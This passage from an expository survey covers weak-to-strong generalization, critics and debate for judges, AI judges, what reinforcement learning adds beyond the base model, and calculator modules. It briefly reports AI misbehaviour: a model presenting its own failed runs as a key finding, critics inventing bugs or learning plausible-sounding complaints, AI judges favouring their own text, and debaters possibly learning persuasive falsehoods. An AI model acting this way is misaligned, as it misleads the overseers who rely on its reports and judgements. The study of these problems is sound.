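*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives similar conditions theoretically: the teacher has to be fairly good, and the student mustn't overfit to its labels. It also proves, under certain assumptions, that a student can beat its teacher by at least the amount they disagree. For squared error, suppose the truth is among the functions the student can represent, those functions form a convex set, and the teacher's labels lie outside it. Training moves the student to the point in the set nearest the labels, which is closer to the truth than the labels were. If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the student ends up differing from the teacher by 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. The result doesn't guarantee any improvement if the student is flexible enough to fit the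 teacher's mistakes, because then they don't disagree.

These gains may not last outside the training data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on labels from models with 1 to 1.7 billion, using three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. One student beat its teacher by 1.48 percentage points on the harmlessness dataset it was trained on, but by only 0.52 on another. A second student had a PGR of 1,537% on its own dataset but did slightly worse than its teacher on a different one. A PGR that high is possible only when the teacher is almost as accurate as the large model trained on correct labels, because the formula then divides by nearly zero. The measure is therefore hard to trust when that gap is small.

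Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels overwrites general knowledge with habits specific to one dataset. They added a penalty for moving the student's internal activations away from those of the original model, and this method was best or joint best in 41 of 60 comparisons. Even with this method, one student scored 2.61 points below its teacher on an unfamiliar dataset.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic in April 2026, reports a much better result. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem as research agents, using a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on preferences between chat answers. The agents reached 0.97 on the same task after five days and about $18,000 of computing. Anthropic's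 summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), adds that the agents' best method also worked on mathematics (0.94) and, less well, on code (0.47).

Several of the agents' methods directly used what the student already knew. One estimated when the teacher was likely to be wrong and used Bayes' rule to combine the teacher's labels with the student's own predictions. Another discarded the half of the labels that fitted worst with the student's internal representations. But the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and get back a score based on the correct labels. Although the student never trained on those labels, the scores guided the agents' choice of method. A developer whose best judges are unreliable would not have such a score.

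The gain also shrank to half a point, which was within the noise, when the researchers tried the Bayesian method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. The base model's preferences between two answers were too weak to correct the labels, though Wen, Qiu and colleagues think the way they asked it to choose may have been too crude. On current evidence, rough guidance is enough only when the model can already clearly distinguish the right answer, and nobody has shown that it can do so for the chat preferences that matter commercially.

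### Judges with help

A labeller who misses an error may recognise it when someone points it out, because a specific criticism is much easier to check than a whole answer. In OpenAI's *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), labellers were given criticisms written by a language model. They found more flaws of every severity, though the largest increase was in minor ones, and gave the answers lower ratings. More criticism isn't necessarily more accurate, but the labellers edited only 15.3% of the model's criticisms they used. They took about as long as before.

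Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained models at OpenAI to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that labellers had rated "flawless", mostly in tasks that had nothing to do with code. ChatGPT had therefore been trained on flawed answers labelled as perfect, though people could see the flaws once they were pointed out. At least part of the apparent ceiling on human judgement therefore applies only when people judge without help.

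The critics sometimes invented bugs, which could lead reviewers into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer. McAleese and colleagues trained the critics themselves with RLHF, so a critic can also learn to write complaints that merely sound right, though this matters less when the reviewer can run the code.

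In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers before a judge. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when a capable opponent is looking for its weakest point. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with 507 people across five experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The questions were about obscure scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and the researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated in short turns, and each person judged one debate.

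Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. When a single model argued for one answer and the judge could question it, a set-up closer to ordinary labelling, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Accuracy rose most, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when several people judged and a weighted vote decided. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate hadn't covered, but this increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was far from statistically significant (p = 1.0).

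The same pattern appeared in an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while one-sided advice lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The advice did the most harm to judges with mainstream views when the model argued against those views, lowering their accuracy from 65.5% to 52.6%.

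Debate therefore helps people, while the one-sided alternative doesn't. But a judge who is right 57.6% of the time on two-option questions is still a poor source of labels, and a developer would need many labels. Also, neither experiment trained the debaters to win. A debater trained against human judges for long enough might learn which false arguments people believe, much as the models in Wen, Zhong and colleagues' experiments did.

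Judges can also rate an answer after seeing its consequences, which avoids what Silver and Sutton call prejudgement. For example, a shopping assistant that wrongly implies a television has some feature gets a good rating before the television arrives and a bad one afterwards. In 2025 Liang and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), in which a language model simulates the consequences of an answer before the evaluator rates it. In tests on advice about purchases, restaurants and online courses, RLHS produced more helpful and honest models than immediate ratings did. Simulation avoids the wait for real consequences, which could take years, but it can reveal a harm only if the simulator predicts it. If a judge wrongly believes a medicine works and the simulator makes the same error, the simulation will show the patient recovering.

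### AI judges in place of people

If people judge poorly, developers can use reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model compares the answers instead of a human labeller. In 2023 Lee and colleagues at Google compared RLAIF with reinforcement learning from human feedback on summaries and dialogue, and people liked the resulting models about equally. That result made AI feedback accepted as a cheap substitute for human feedback. It didn't show that AI judges can improve a model further than human judges can, because people did the final judging and would have missed any mistake they shared with the AI judge.

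According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), developers rely heavily on expert labels, ratings by AI models or both for work that no program can check, such as creative writing and the design of experiments. When developers try to make the AI ratings more reliable, they often ask experts to write the marking criteria. This takes less of the experts' time than judging the answers, but the result still depends on what they think to include.

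Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic makes a weak AI judge more accurate. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a second copy of that model acted as the critic by agreeing or disagreeing with the solution, and the weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In one pairing, the judge could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles, while the stronger model could solve 62.5%. The judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than with only the solver's defence in three of five pairings, and the critic made no difference in the other two. A single critique helped about as much as a full debate.

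Most of the improvement came from judges accepting wrong solutions 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often. Accepting wrong solutions is the error that matters most for training. In the earlier example, if the judge accepted 12% of wrong solutions instead of 20%, the multiplier would rise from 4.5 to 7.5.

In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right from wrong, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. But an AI judge that gains no better information has little reason to improve, and Carro and colleagues' results also suggest this. In one of their set-ups, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could have been due to chance.

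None of Carro and colleagues' methods for combining AI judges significantly improved accuracy, while the weighted vote worked for human judges. This would be expected if the AI judges make the same mistakes. In panels of copies of one model, a lone judge that started out right switched to the wrong answer more often than a lone judge that started out wrong switched to the right one. The opposite happened in panels of different models.

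AI judges also tend to prefer text written by AI, and often their own, a bias that people don't have. In *AI AI Bias* (2024), Laurito, Davis and colleagues had models including GPT-4 choose between products or academic papers based on descriptions, and the models tended to choose those described by a language model. Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) quotes the abstract of a hiring experiment that put models' bias towards their own résumés over human-written ones at 68% to 88%, after controlling for content quality. Better models may not fix this, since a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, reported in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), found that greater capability didn't reduce self-preference and sometimes made it worse.

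A judge that favours its own text over an equally good one is unfair but doesn't lower quality. It would do more damage if it preferred its own work to better human work, and on some professional tasks people's work is still better. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Models can also misread their own mistakes. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the length limit for answers so low that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

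A model that can't detect such a mistake in its own report is unlikely to penalise it when acting as a judge. If it also gave higher scores to reports that shared its own habits, reinforcement learning would amplify that preference, just as it amplifies labellers' preference for agreement.

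## Can feedback add abilities that the base model lacks?

Even if judges were perfect, giving every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer a reward of 0, they could reward only the answers that the model wrote. If it never wrote a correct one, the model would learn nothing from the feedback. Better labelling doesn't remove this base-model limit.

### The invisible leash

With these rewards, the formula for ideal preference training multiplies the starting probability of every correct answer by e^β and leaves the wrong ones alone, before rescaling the results. If the starting model answers correctly with probability c, the tuned model does so with probability

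c · e^β / (1 − c + c · e^β).

At β = 5, a model goes from being right 1% of the time to 60%. If c, the share of the time it was right at the start, is zero, it stays at zero for any β.

The support of a model is the set of answers to which it gives a probability above zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, originally stated the limit as a theorem, which Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, restate. For any prompt, the support of a model trained on automatic checks lies inside the support of its base model:

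supp(p) ⊆ supp(p₀).

The theorem is about automatic checks, but the same reasoning covers a reward model fitted to human choices.

Taken literally, the theorem rules out almost nothing, because language models compute probabilities with the softmax function, whose output is never exactly zero. Wu and colleagues make this point in the current version of their paper, which no longer contains the theorem and measures what models can reach in practice. The important question is how improbable a correct answer can be before training fails to find it.

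### Base models with many attempts

Researchers usually use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, to estimate which problems a model can solve. If each attempt succeeds with probability c, pass@k is 1 − (1 − c)^k. A 1% chance per attempt gives about 92% over 256 attempts, while a one-in-a-million chance gives 0.03%. Repeated failure doesn't prove that a model is incapable. Wu and colleagues calculated that a model could fail 8,192 times in a row and still have a success rate of about one in 2,700, at 95% confidence.

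In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to compare models before and after training on automatic checks. The checks used the correct answers, so labellers' mistakes can't explain any limit they found. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, along with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. The six sets of problems ranged from school exercises to AIME, an American competition exam. They ran similar comparisons on programming and on mathematics with pictures.

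The trained models did better with one attempt, but on every benchmark the base models caught up and then overtook them, usually after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, one of the six sets, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 kept falling. On AIME, the trained model solved almost nothing that the base model couldn't.

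A model given enough attempts may reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read some of the base model's reasoning. They looked at 25 school problems that it had solved in less than 5% of its attempts, and found at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of them. Luck is even less likely to explain success in programming, where an answer has to pass every test.

Average pass@1 can rise even when training leaves a model unable to solve some problems it could solve before. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

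The ideal formula can't produce this pattern. Wu and colleagues prove that applying it to each question separately never lowers the chance of a correct answer, so pass@k can't fall at any k. The losses must come from ways that real training departs from the ideal, such as adjusting one network for every question at once. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves, under a stated assumption, that training which concentrates a model's answers improves pass@1 only by giving up some success on other prompts.

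### Small improvements multiply

Making existing abilities more reliable can let a model complete long tasks that were practically impossible for it before, even if it could already do every step some of the time. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and the base model gets each one right 60% of the time, independently of the others. It completes the whole task about 0.004% of the time and would need about 19,000 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model completes the task 36% of the time.

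This argument does not show how the steps become reliable. If developers reward only finished tasks, the base model gets about four rewards in 100,000 attempts at a 20-step task, which is very little to learn from. They can start with shorter tasks instead. The model completes a five-step task 8% of the time, and what it learns from those tasks may carry over to longer ones of 20 steps.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how rare a success can be before training fails to reinforce it. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text games in which a familiar tool, such as a key for a chest, usually works. In some games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the player has to switch to another tool, such as a hammer. The researchers controlled how often the games showed this switch at the right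 moment, then trained the models further with a reward for winning.

When the switch appeared in 1 in 23 relevant decisions, 9 out of 10 runs with small groups of attempts learned it. When it appeared in 1 in 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it, and training cut its already small probability by a quarter to a half. The key still worked most of the time, so the reward kept reinforcing its use.

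The algorithm compares attempts at the same problem in groups, and the model can learn the switch from a group only if at least one attempt in it switches and succeeds. Runs had an even chance of learning the switch when the expected number of such groups was about 35. The chance was one in ten with 10 expected groups and nine in ten with 80. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned with the original amount. For a switch ten times rarer still, the same rule implies that a run would need about 40 times the original training for an even chance. This evidence suggests that the base-model limit depends largely on the amount of training, though the amount needed rises quickly as the switch becomes rarer.

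In most runs, the model learned to switch tools for all nine tested rules or for none. In one successful run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. A network can therefore transfer a skill from problems where it earned rewards to one where it earned none. The reweighting formula does not account for this effect because it treats each prompt separately.

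### Combining skills the model already has

A model may also be able to do each part of a task without ever having combined them. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught models individual functions but not their combinations, then applied reinforcement learning. The models learned to combine the functions, which the researchers count as a new skill.

Other studies have had less success. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen examples of two-part problems learned through reinforcement learning to solve problems with three to five parts. Models that hadn't seen those examples didn't improve, although they could solve each part. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills but usually failed when a problem required two of them together. Their accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

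In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) proposes that the conflict arises because the effect of training depends on whether the base model can carry out the parts of a solution and whether it ever produces a complete one.

| Can the base model do each part? | Does it produce whole solutions? | What Qu expects |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Often enough to find by sampling | Reinforcement learning makes them reliable |
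| Yes | Hardly ever | Reinforcement learning can teach the combination if some attempts succeed; otherwise the model needs examples or easier tasks first |
| No | Hardly ever | The model needs to learn the missing parts first, for instance from demonstrations |

In tests on three small language models, some models that could reliably do every part of a task still failed to improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked examples that combined the parts was enough to get reinforcement learning started. The tasks were artificial, and the parts of a real proof or program are much harder to list, so the explanation is plausible but hard to apply.

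Rewarding correct final answers can also reinforce a wrong method. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) analyses simple cases in which faulty steps sometimes lead to the right result. If the base model picks the correct step often enough, training reinforces it. Otherwise training may settle on the faulty one, even though the checker always judges the final answer correctly.

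### Training for longer

*ProRL* challenges the pass@k results, reporting that prolonged reinforcement learning found strategies that the base model couldn't reach even with extensive sampling. NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* describes a later version, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that trained for more than 3,000 steps and kept improving in both pass@1 and pass@k.

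Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, tested both versions against the base model on 3,404 questions, with up to 8,192 attempts at each. The later version solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model solved. On a separate set of puzzles, the first version's results varied greatly from task to task.

| Puzzle | One attempt: base, trained | Many attempts: base, trained |
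|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, hard version | 12%, 96% | 100%, 100% (2,048 attempts) |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 0%, 88% | 90%, 100% (4,096 attempts) |
| Transforming a row of digits | 1%, 4% | 57%, 68% (2,048 attempts) |
| Counting animals' legs | 4%, 28% | 40%, 30% (1,024 attempts) |

Graph colouring puzzles require the model to give connected points different colours. Given enough attempts, the base model solved 90% of the 20-point puzzles, but a user who wanted only one answer would have thought it couldn't solve them. Some of the apparent gains on puzzles like these may come from learning the format that the checker accepts. Wu and colleagues allowed for this by adjusting the prompts and accepting other ways of writing an answer.

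Other experiments found larger gains. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used families of artificial programming problems that the starting model had failed on every one of many attempts. After a long period with almost no reward, the model's accuracy rose abruptly to near perfect. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, a model learned simple rules for rewriting strings of symbols and then received a reward only for correct final answers. It then solved new problems that, before the reward training, it had rarely solved even with many more attempts. Because the researchers knew exactly what the model had learned beforehand, this is better evidence of a new ability than a test on a model trained on the web.

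Two further studies show that the answer depends on the problems and the training method. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a trained model solved 29 school problems that its base model had got wrong, but the base model also solved all 29 when given up to 64 attempts. These problems weren't far beyond the base model, which was already right on 23.5% of attempts. The same study found modest real improvements after longer training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts, while the trained version solved 19. The researchers cancelled a longer run because of this result, but they hadn't tested ProRL's method.

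These studies show that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base model can do in practice, but not that it usually does. On ordinary mathematics and programming problems, the models in the pass@k comparisons mostly became more reliable at what they could already do, and many could solve a narrower range of problems than before. Clear gains appeared mainly on artificial tasks, where the model already had the component skills and researchers could supply plenty of practice.

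The pass@k comparisons also cover only fairly small models, with at most 32 billion parameters, and language models have since achieved much more. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) mentions a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. A model couldn't have copied that proof from the web. But the proof doesn't show how often the base model would have found it, so it doesn't settle the question either.

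People can add missing abilities more directly by showing the model what to write. Yue and colleagues found that imitating a stronger model's chains of thought, unlike reinforcement learning, raised pass@k at every k. Wu and colleagues compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same dataset and base model. On Minerva, reinforcement learning scored higher with one attempt (41% to 36%), but fine-tuning scored higher with 256 attempts (67% to 55%). A labeller who writes out a solution can therefore teach the model something that a labeller who only chooses between its answers can't. But the labeller has to be able to solve the problem, so the limit of imitation still applies.

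### A fixed amount of computation per token

A model that has to give the product of two long numbers immediately, without writing out intermediate steps, often gets it wrong because it can't do enough computation before answering. Anyone with a calculator can check the product, and the web has many explanations of long multiplication, so neither labellers' judgement nor missing knowledge explains the failure.

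Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that produce each token by passing the text through a fixed series of layers. The number of layers, 94 in Qwen3-235B, is the same for easy and hard questions. Each layer does many calculations at once, but a calculation that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer.

Long multiplication requires calculating many results in sequence. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) sets out the calculation, with aᵢ and bⱼ as the digits of the two factors, numbered from the right starting at zero. The total for column k is the sum of every aᵢ · bⱼ with i + j = k, plus the carry from the column to its right. The last digit of that total is digit k of the answer, and the rest is carried to the next column on the left.

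For 47 × 86, the units column is 7 × 6 = 42, which gives a 2 and a carry of 4. The tens column is 4 × 6 + 7 × 8 + 4 = 84, which gives a 4 and a carry of 8. The hundreds column is 4 × 8 + 8 = 40, so the product is 4,042. A model that writes the answer from left to right has to begin with the 4 of 40, which would have been the 3 of 32 without the carry. It therefore has to do the whole calculation before it writes the first digit. Multiplying two n-digit numbers takes n² single-digit products, so the work grows quickly with n while the model's number of layers stays the same.

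A chain of thought gives the model more computation. Each token it writes becomes part of the text it reads next, so writing a hundred tokens allows a hundred passes through the layers, each building on the last. With realistic numerical precision, a transformer of fixed depth that answers at once can solve only problems in the complexity class TC⁰. Circuits can solve these problems with a reasonable number of components and a number of layers that stays fixed however long the input is. If the transformer can first write enough intermediate steps, it can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input's length.

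Merrill and Sabharwal proved the result about written steps in 2024. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) cites it alongside work by Li and colleagues, who found that written steps help particularly with serial problems, where each step depends on the one before.

Multiplication belongs to TC⁰, so this result doesn't rule out a large enough transformer multiplying long numbers in one step, but it also doesn't guarantee that training will produce one that can. UChicago News' *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* reports that models with 2 to 12 layers all scored below 1% on products of two four-digit numbers after standard fine-tuning, so extra layers alone didn't help. Researchers had more success with a method that starts with written steps and gradually removes them. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*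 shows that a model trained this way combines the partial products needed for each digit, while a normally fine-tuned one doesn't, so part of the difficulty is learning the procedure.

Written steps help only if each one is small enough for the model to do. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer model that wrote out its working for 983 × 43. It got the sub-products right and could add two numbers almost perfectly, but it tried to add all the sub-products in one step and answered 43,992 instead of 42,269.

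### How well models multiply without help

Dziri and colleagues studied multiplication in *Faith and Fate* (2023), when language models were much worse at it. They proved that if a model has a fixed chance of getting each row of a long multiplication wrong, a wrong final answer becomes almost certain as the number of rows grows. For example, a model with an independent 2% chance of error on each row gets every row right 82% of the time for a 10-digit multiplier and 13% of the time for a 100-digit one. The proof doesn't limit how far developers can reduce the error rate.

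Language models have become much better at multiplying large numbers. *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test on a personal website, consists of seven multiplication problems, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In May 2025 no model solved the last one. In June 2026 GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 solved all seven. Models like these can write out long chains of thought, so a perfect score doesn't mean that they can multiply nine-digit numbers in one step.

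Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models on multiplication, making them answer immediately with no written steps. Most got more than 90% of three-digit problems right, and Qwen3.5-397B reached 90.6% on four-digit numbers after seeing ten examples. Models can multiply larger numbers this way than they could in 2023, but five-digit numbers, which a child could multiply on paper, were still too hard for leading models.

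The remaining errors come mostly from mishandling carries and putting digits in the wrong columns. Bolton and colleagues gave 16,991 multiplications to five small models, with up to 3 billion parameters, which also had to answer immediately. The models made more mistakes when more columns produced a carry. Wrong answers were usually close, and those of one model, Qwen3.5-2B, were off by only 1.1% on average. When this model got the tens digit wrong, the digit it gave still had the right parity (odd or even) 93% of the time, compared with about 44% expected by chance. An example of such an error would be answering 4,082 instead of 4,042 for 47 × 86. In the leading digits of the longest products, most of its errors were off by one, as they would be after a missed carry. The model seems to compute the rough size of the answer and some properties of its digits separately, without always getting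 the exact digits. Models from other families didn't show the parity pattern, so this explanation may not apply to them.

Larger models make related mistakes in addition. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) finds that they add digits from the wrong columns and get a carry wrong when a column's total is at the threshold for carrying. Together, these two kinds of mistake account for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's.

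Better judges would do little to reduce these arithmetic errors, because anyone can already check the answers perfectly. More training can make the errors rarer, but a network has the same number of layers for a 50-digit product as for a two-digit one. Writing out the steps helps, but a long calculation has many steps to get wrong. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers involves 10,000 single-digit products, and a model that gets one in 10,000 such products wrong on average would get them all right only 37% of the time. A model can instead use a short tool call to run a program that does the whole calculation exactly. A calculator is useful because a model can compute only so much unaided. It would do little about the judgement ceiling, because it wouldn't help labellers decide which of two essays is better argued.

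## What does a calculation module add?

A language model that has to find 324 × 87,332 can work out the product itself or leave it to a component that computes exactly. Developers have tried two designs for such a component. In one, the model writes a request, an outside program calculates 28,295,568, and the result is added to the text. In the other, the calculator is part of the network, and the model writes the answer without making a request. A model's fixed number of layers limits the multiplication it can do unaided, and both designs get around this limit.

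### Calling an outside program

To use an outside calculator, the model writes something like calc(324*87332). The software running the model recognises the pattern, pauses the model, evaluates the expression and adds the result to the text. The model then continues from there. It still has to choose the operation and copy the eight digits, but the calculator does the multiplication.

GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021, included an early calculation module. Its worked solutions put each calculation in double angle brackets, and a model fine-tuned on them learns to do the same. When the model writes the equals sign inside the brackets, a calculator supplies the result, so the model doesn't have to predict it.

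A year later the company AI21 Labs proposed a more general design in *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022). MRKL, pronounced "miracle", stands for Modular Reasoning, Knowledge and Language. The design has a collection of modules and a router, a specialised neural network that decides which module should receive each question. Some modules are language models, and others are ordinary programs, such as a calculator, a currency converter or a link to a database. A module's output can be the final answer or the input to another module. A question that suits no specialised module goes to a large general-purpose language model. Developers who add a module have to retrain only the router.

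The router can pass a question to another language model unchanged, but for a calculator it has to extract the operation and the numbers from the text. This is easy for "How much is 324 times 87332?" and harder for "I lost one ball", because recognizing the subtraction requires knowing what losing something means.

Karpas and colleagues tested the extraction step with a 7-billion-parameter model. They kept its weights fixed and trained only ten artificial tokens placed in front of each question. The calculator did all the arithmetic, so every wrong answer occurred because the model had given it the wrong numbers or the wrong operation.

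| Training questions | Test questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Adding one-digit numbers | Adding numbers of one to nine digits | 100% |
| Multiplying one-digit numbers | Multiplying numbers of one to nine digits | 98–100% |
| Numbers written as words | Numbers written as digits | 98.7% |
| Numbers written as digits | Numbers written as words | 15.6% |
| One operation | Adding a number to a product | 1% |

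GPT-3 without a calculator added two-digit numbers perfectly but got only 9.3% of five-digit additions right. The model with the calculator only had to copy the digits, so the length of the numbers hardly affected its accuracy. The wording of the question, however, had a large effect. After training on single operations, the model could handle many questions with two, but it almost always failed on questions like "What is the sum of 2 and the product of 4 and 8?" A wider range of training examples helped, though not with every phrasing.

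### From single calculations to whole programs

The MRKL experiment used training questions generated from templates, whereas Toolformer (Schick et al., 2023) let the language model produce its own examples. As *IGC* (Dietz and Klakow, 2025) summarises the method, the model inserts tool calls that it predicts would be useful into existing text. Developers then run the calls and keep those whose results make the text easier for the model to predict. For example, in the sentence "The warehouse holds 324 crates of 87,332 screws, or 28,295,568 screws in all", they would keep a call that multiplies the first two numbers, because its result makes the third much easier to predict, and discard a call that adds them. This selection doesn't require labellers, because the existing text shows which calls are useful.

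A calculator call evaluates one expression, but many problems need several steps. In methods such as program-aided language models (PAL), the model writes its solution as a short program, and a Python interpreter runs it. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) traces today's code interpreters to this work. A current model can write a program, read the output, and then correct the program or write another. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to train models on the whole process.

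In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for any other. They gradually raised the number of times the model could use the Python interpreter on one problem from two to four. They also excluded the interpreter's output from the training loss so that the model wouldn't learn to predict that output.

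On competition problems, the trained model used an average of 1,726 tokens and answered 34.4% correctly. A model of similar size that reasoned at length in text used 13,831 tokens and answered 44.7% correctly. Running code therefore uses far fewer tokens than writing everything out, but it didn't fully replace the longer reasoning.

### A calculator inside the network

Dietz and Klakow wanted to avoid calls altogether. Sending data to an outside program takes time, and they suspected that writing calls distracts a model from its main task. Their Integrated Gated Calculator (IGC) sits after the first layer of Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters. They left Llama's own weights unchanged and trained 17 million new ones, about 0.2% of the total. The module answers 324 × 87,332 in three steps:

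1. **Input mapping.** When the user's message ends, this component searches it for the tokens that describe the calculation. It outputs probabilities for each digit of both numbers and for the operation.
2. **Calculator.** This takes the most probable digits and operation, computes 28,295,568 exactly, and outputs its digits. It runs on the same chip as the rest of the network and has nothing to train.
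3. **Output mapping.** This uses the result to change the network's internal activations for the tokens that follow. A gate, which is a number computed separately for each token, controls the size of the change. A gate close to zero leaves the token almost as it was.

Llama's remaining layers then turn the altered activations into a written answer.

The calculator makes the module harder to train. A neural network normally learns from how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. But if the input mapping raises the probability of a correct 3 from 0.80 to 0.81, the calculator still receives a 3 and gives the same result. The error in the final answer therefore doesn't indicate how to adjust the input mapping's parameters.

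Dietz and Klakow solved this by giving the input mapping its own training loss. They labelled every training question with the correct numbers and operation, and the loss fell as the mapping assigned these labels more probability. Early in training, when the input mapping still made many mistakes, they fed the correct result to the output mapping so that it could start learning straight away.

The way Llama splits numbers into tokens also mattered. It groups digits in threes from the left, so 87332 becomes 873 and 32. If the module also counts positions from the left, the fourth digit is always in the second token, but if it counts from the right, the token containing a given position depends on the number's length. Versions that counted from the right often learned no more than a model without a calculator.

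Dietz and Klakow tested the module on BIG-bench Arithmetic, a benchmark with numbers of up to five digits. They also fine-tuned a second copy of Llama on the same data, with the same number of extra parameters but no calculator.

| Operation | Without calculator | With calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 99% |
| Subtraction | 88% | 99% |
| Multiplication | 22% | 99% |
| Division | 75% | 98% |

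The calculator helped most with multiplication. It computes exactly, so most of the remaining errors presumably come from reading the numbers or writing out the result. Dietz and Klakow think division results were slightly worse because the benchmark's numbers were chosen differently from those in their training data.

Dietz and Klakow didn't test word problems, which they consider outside the module's scope. Each of their examples asked for one calculation in a simple format, such as "What is 324 times 87332?" The module didn't disturb other tasks, but they checked this only on questions that were easy to tell apart from arithmetic. Their version handles numbers of up to ten digits, a limit that developers have to set before training. They also suggest including the module in a base model's initial training, so that the model could learn to use it within larger tasks, but they haven't tried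 this.

### Designs from 2026

The IGC experiment didn't include a model trained to write calls. Flamant, Ghai and Shimizu (2026) made a closer comparison in *The Bicameral Model*, using a design that combines the two approaches. They ran two copies of a half-billion-parameter model side by side. The second copy wrote calculator calls, but the results reached the first only through its internal activations, via a small trained network with gates. They compared this hidden channel with ordinary written calls, using the same base model and number of trainable parameters.

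| Design | Arithmetic | GSM8K | GSM8K reworded with decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calculator | 37.7% | 50.0% | 13.4% |
| Hidden channel | 95.7% | 36.2% | 15.0% |
| Written call | 99.98% | 49.0% | 32.4% |

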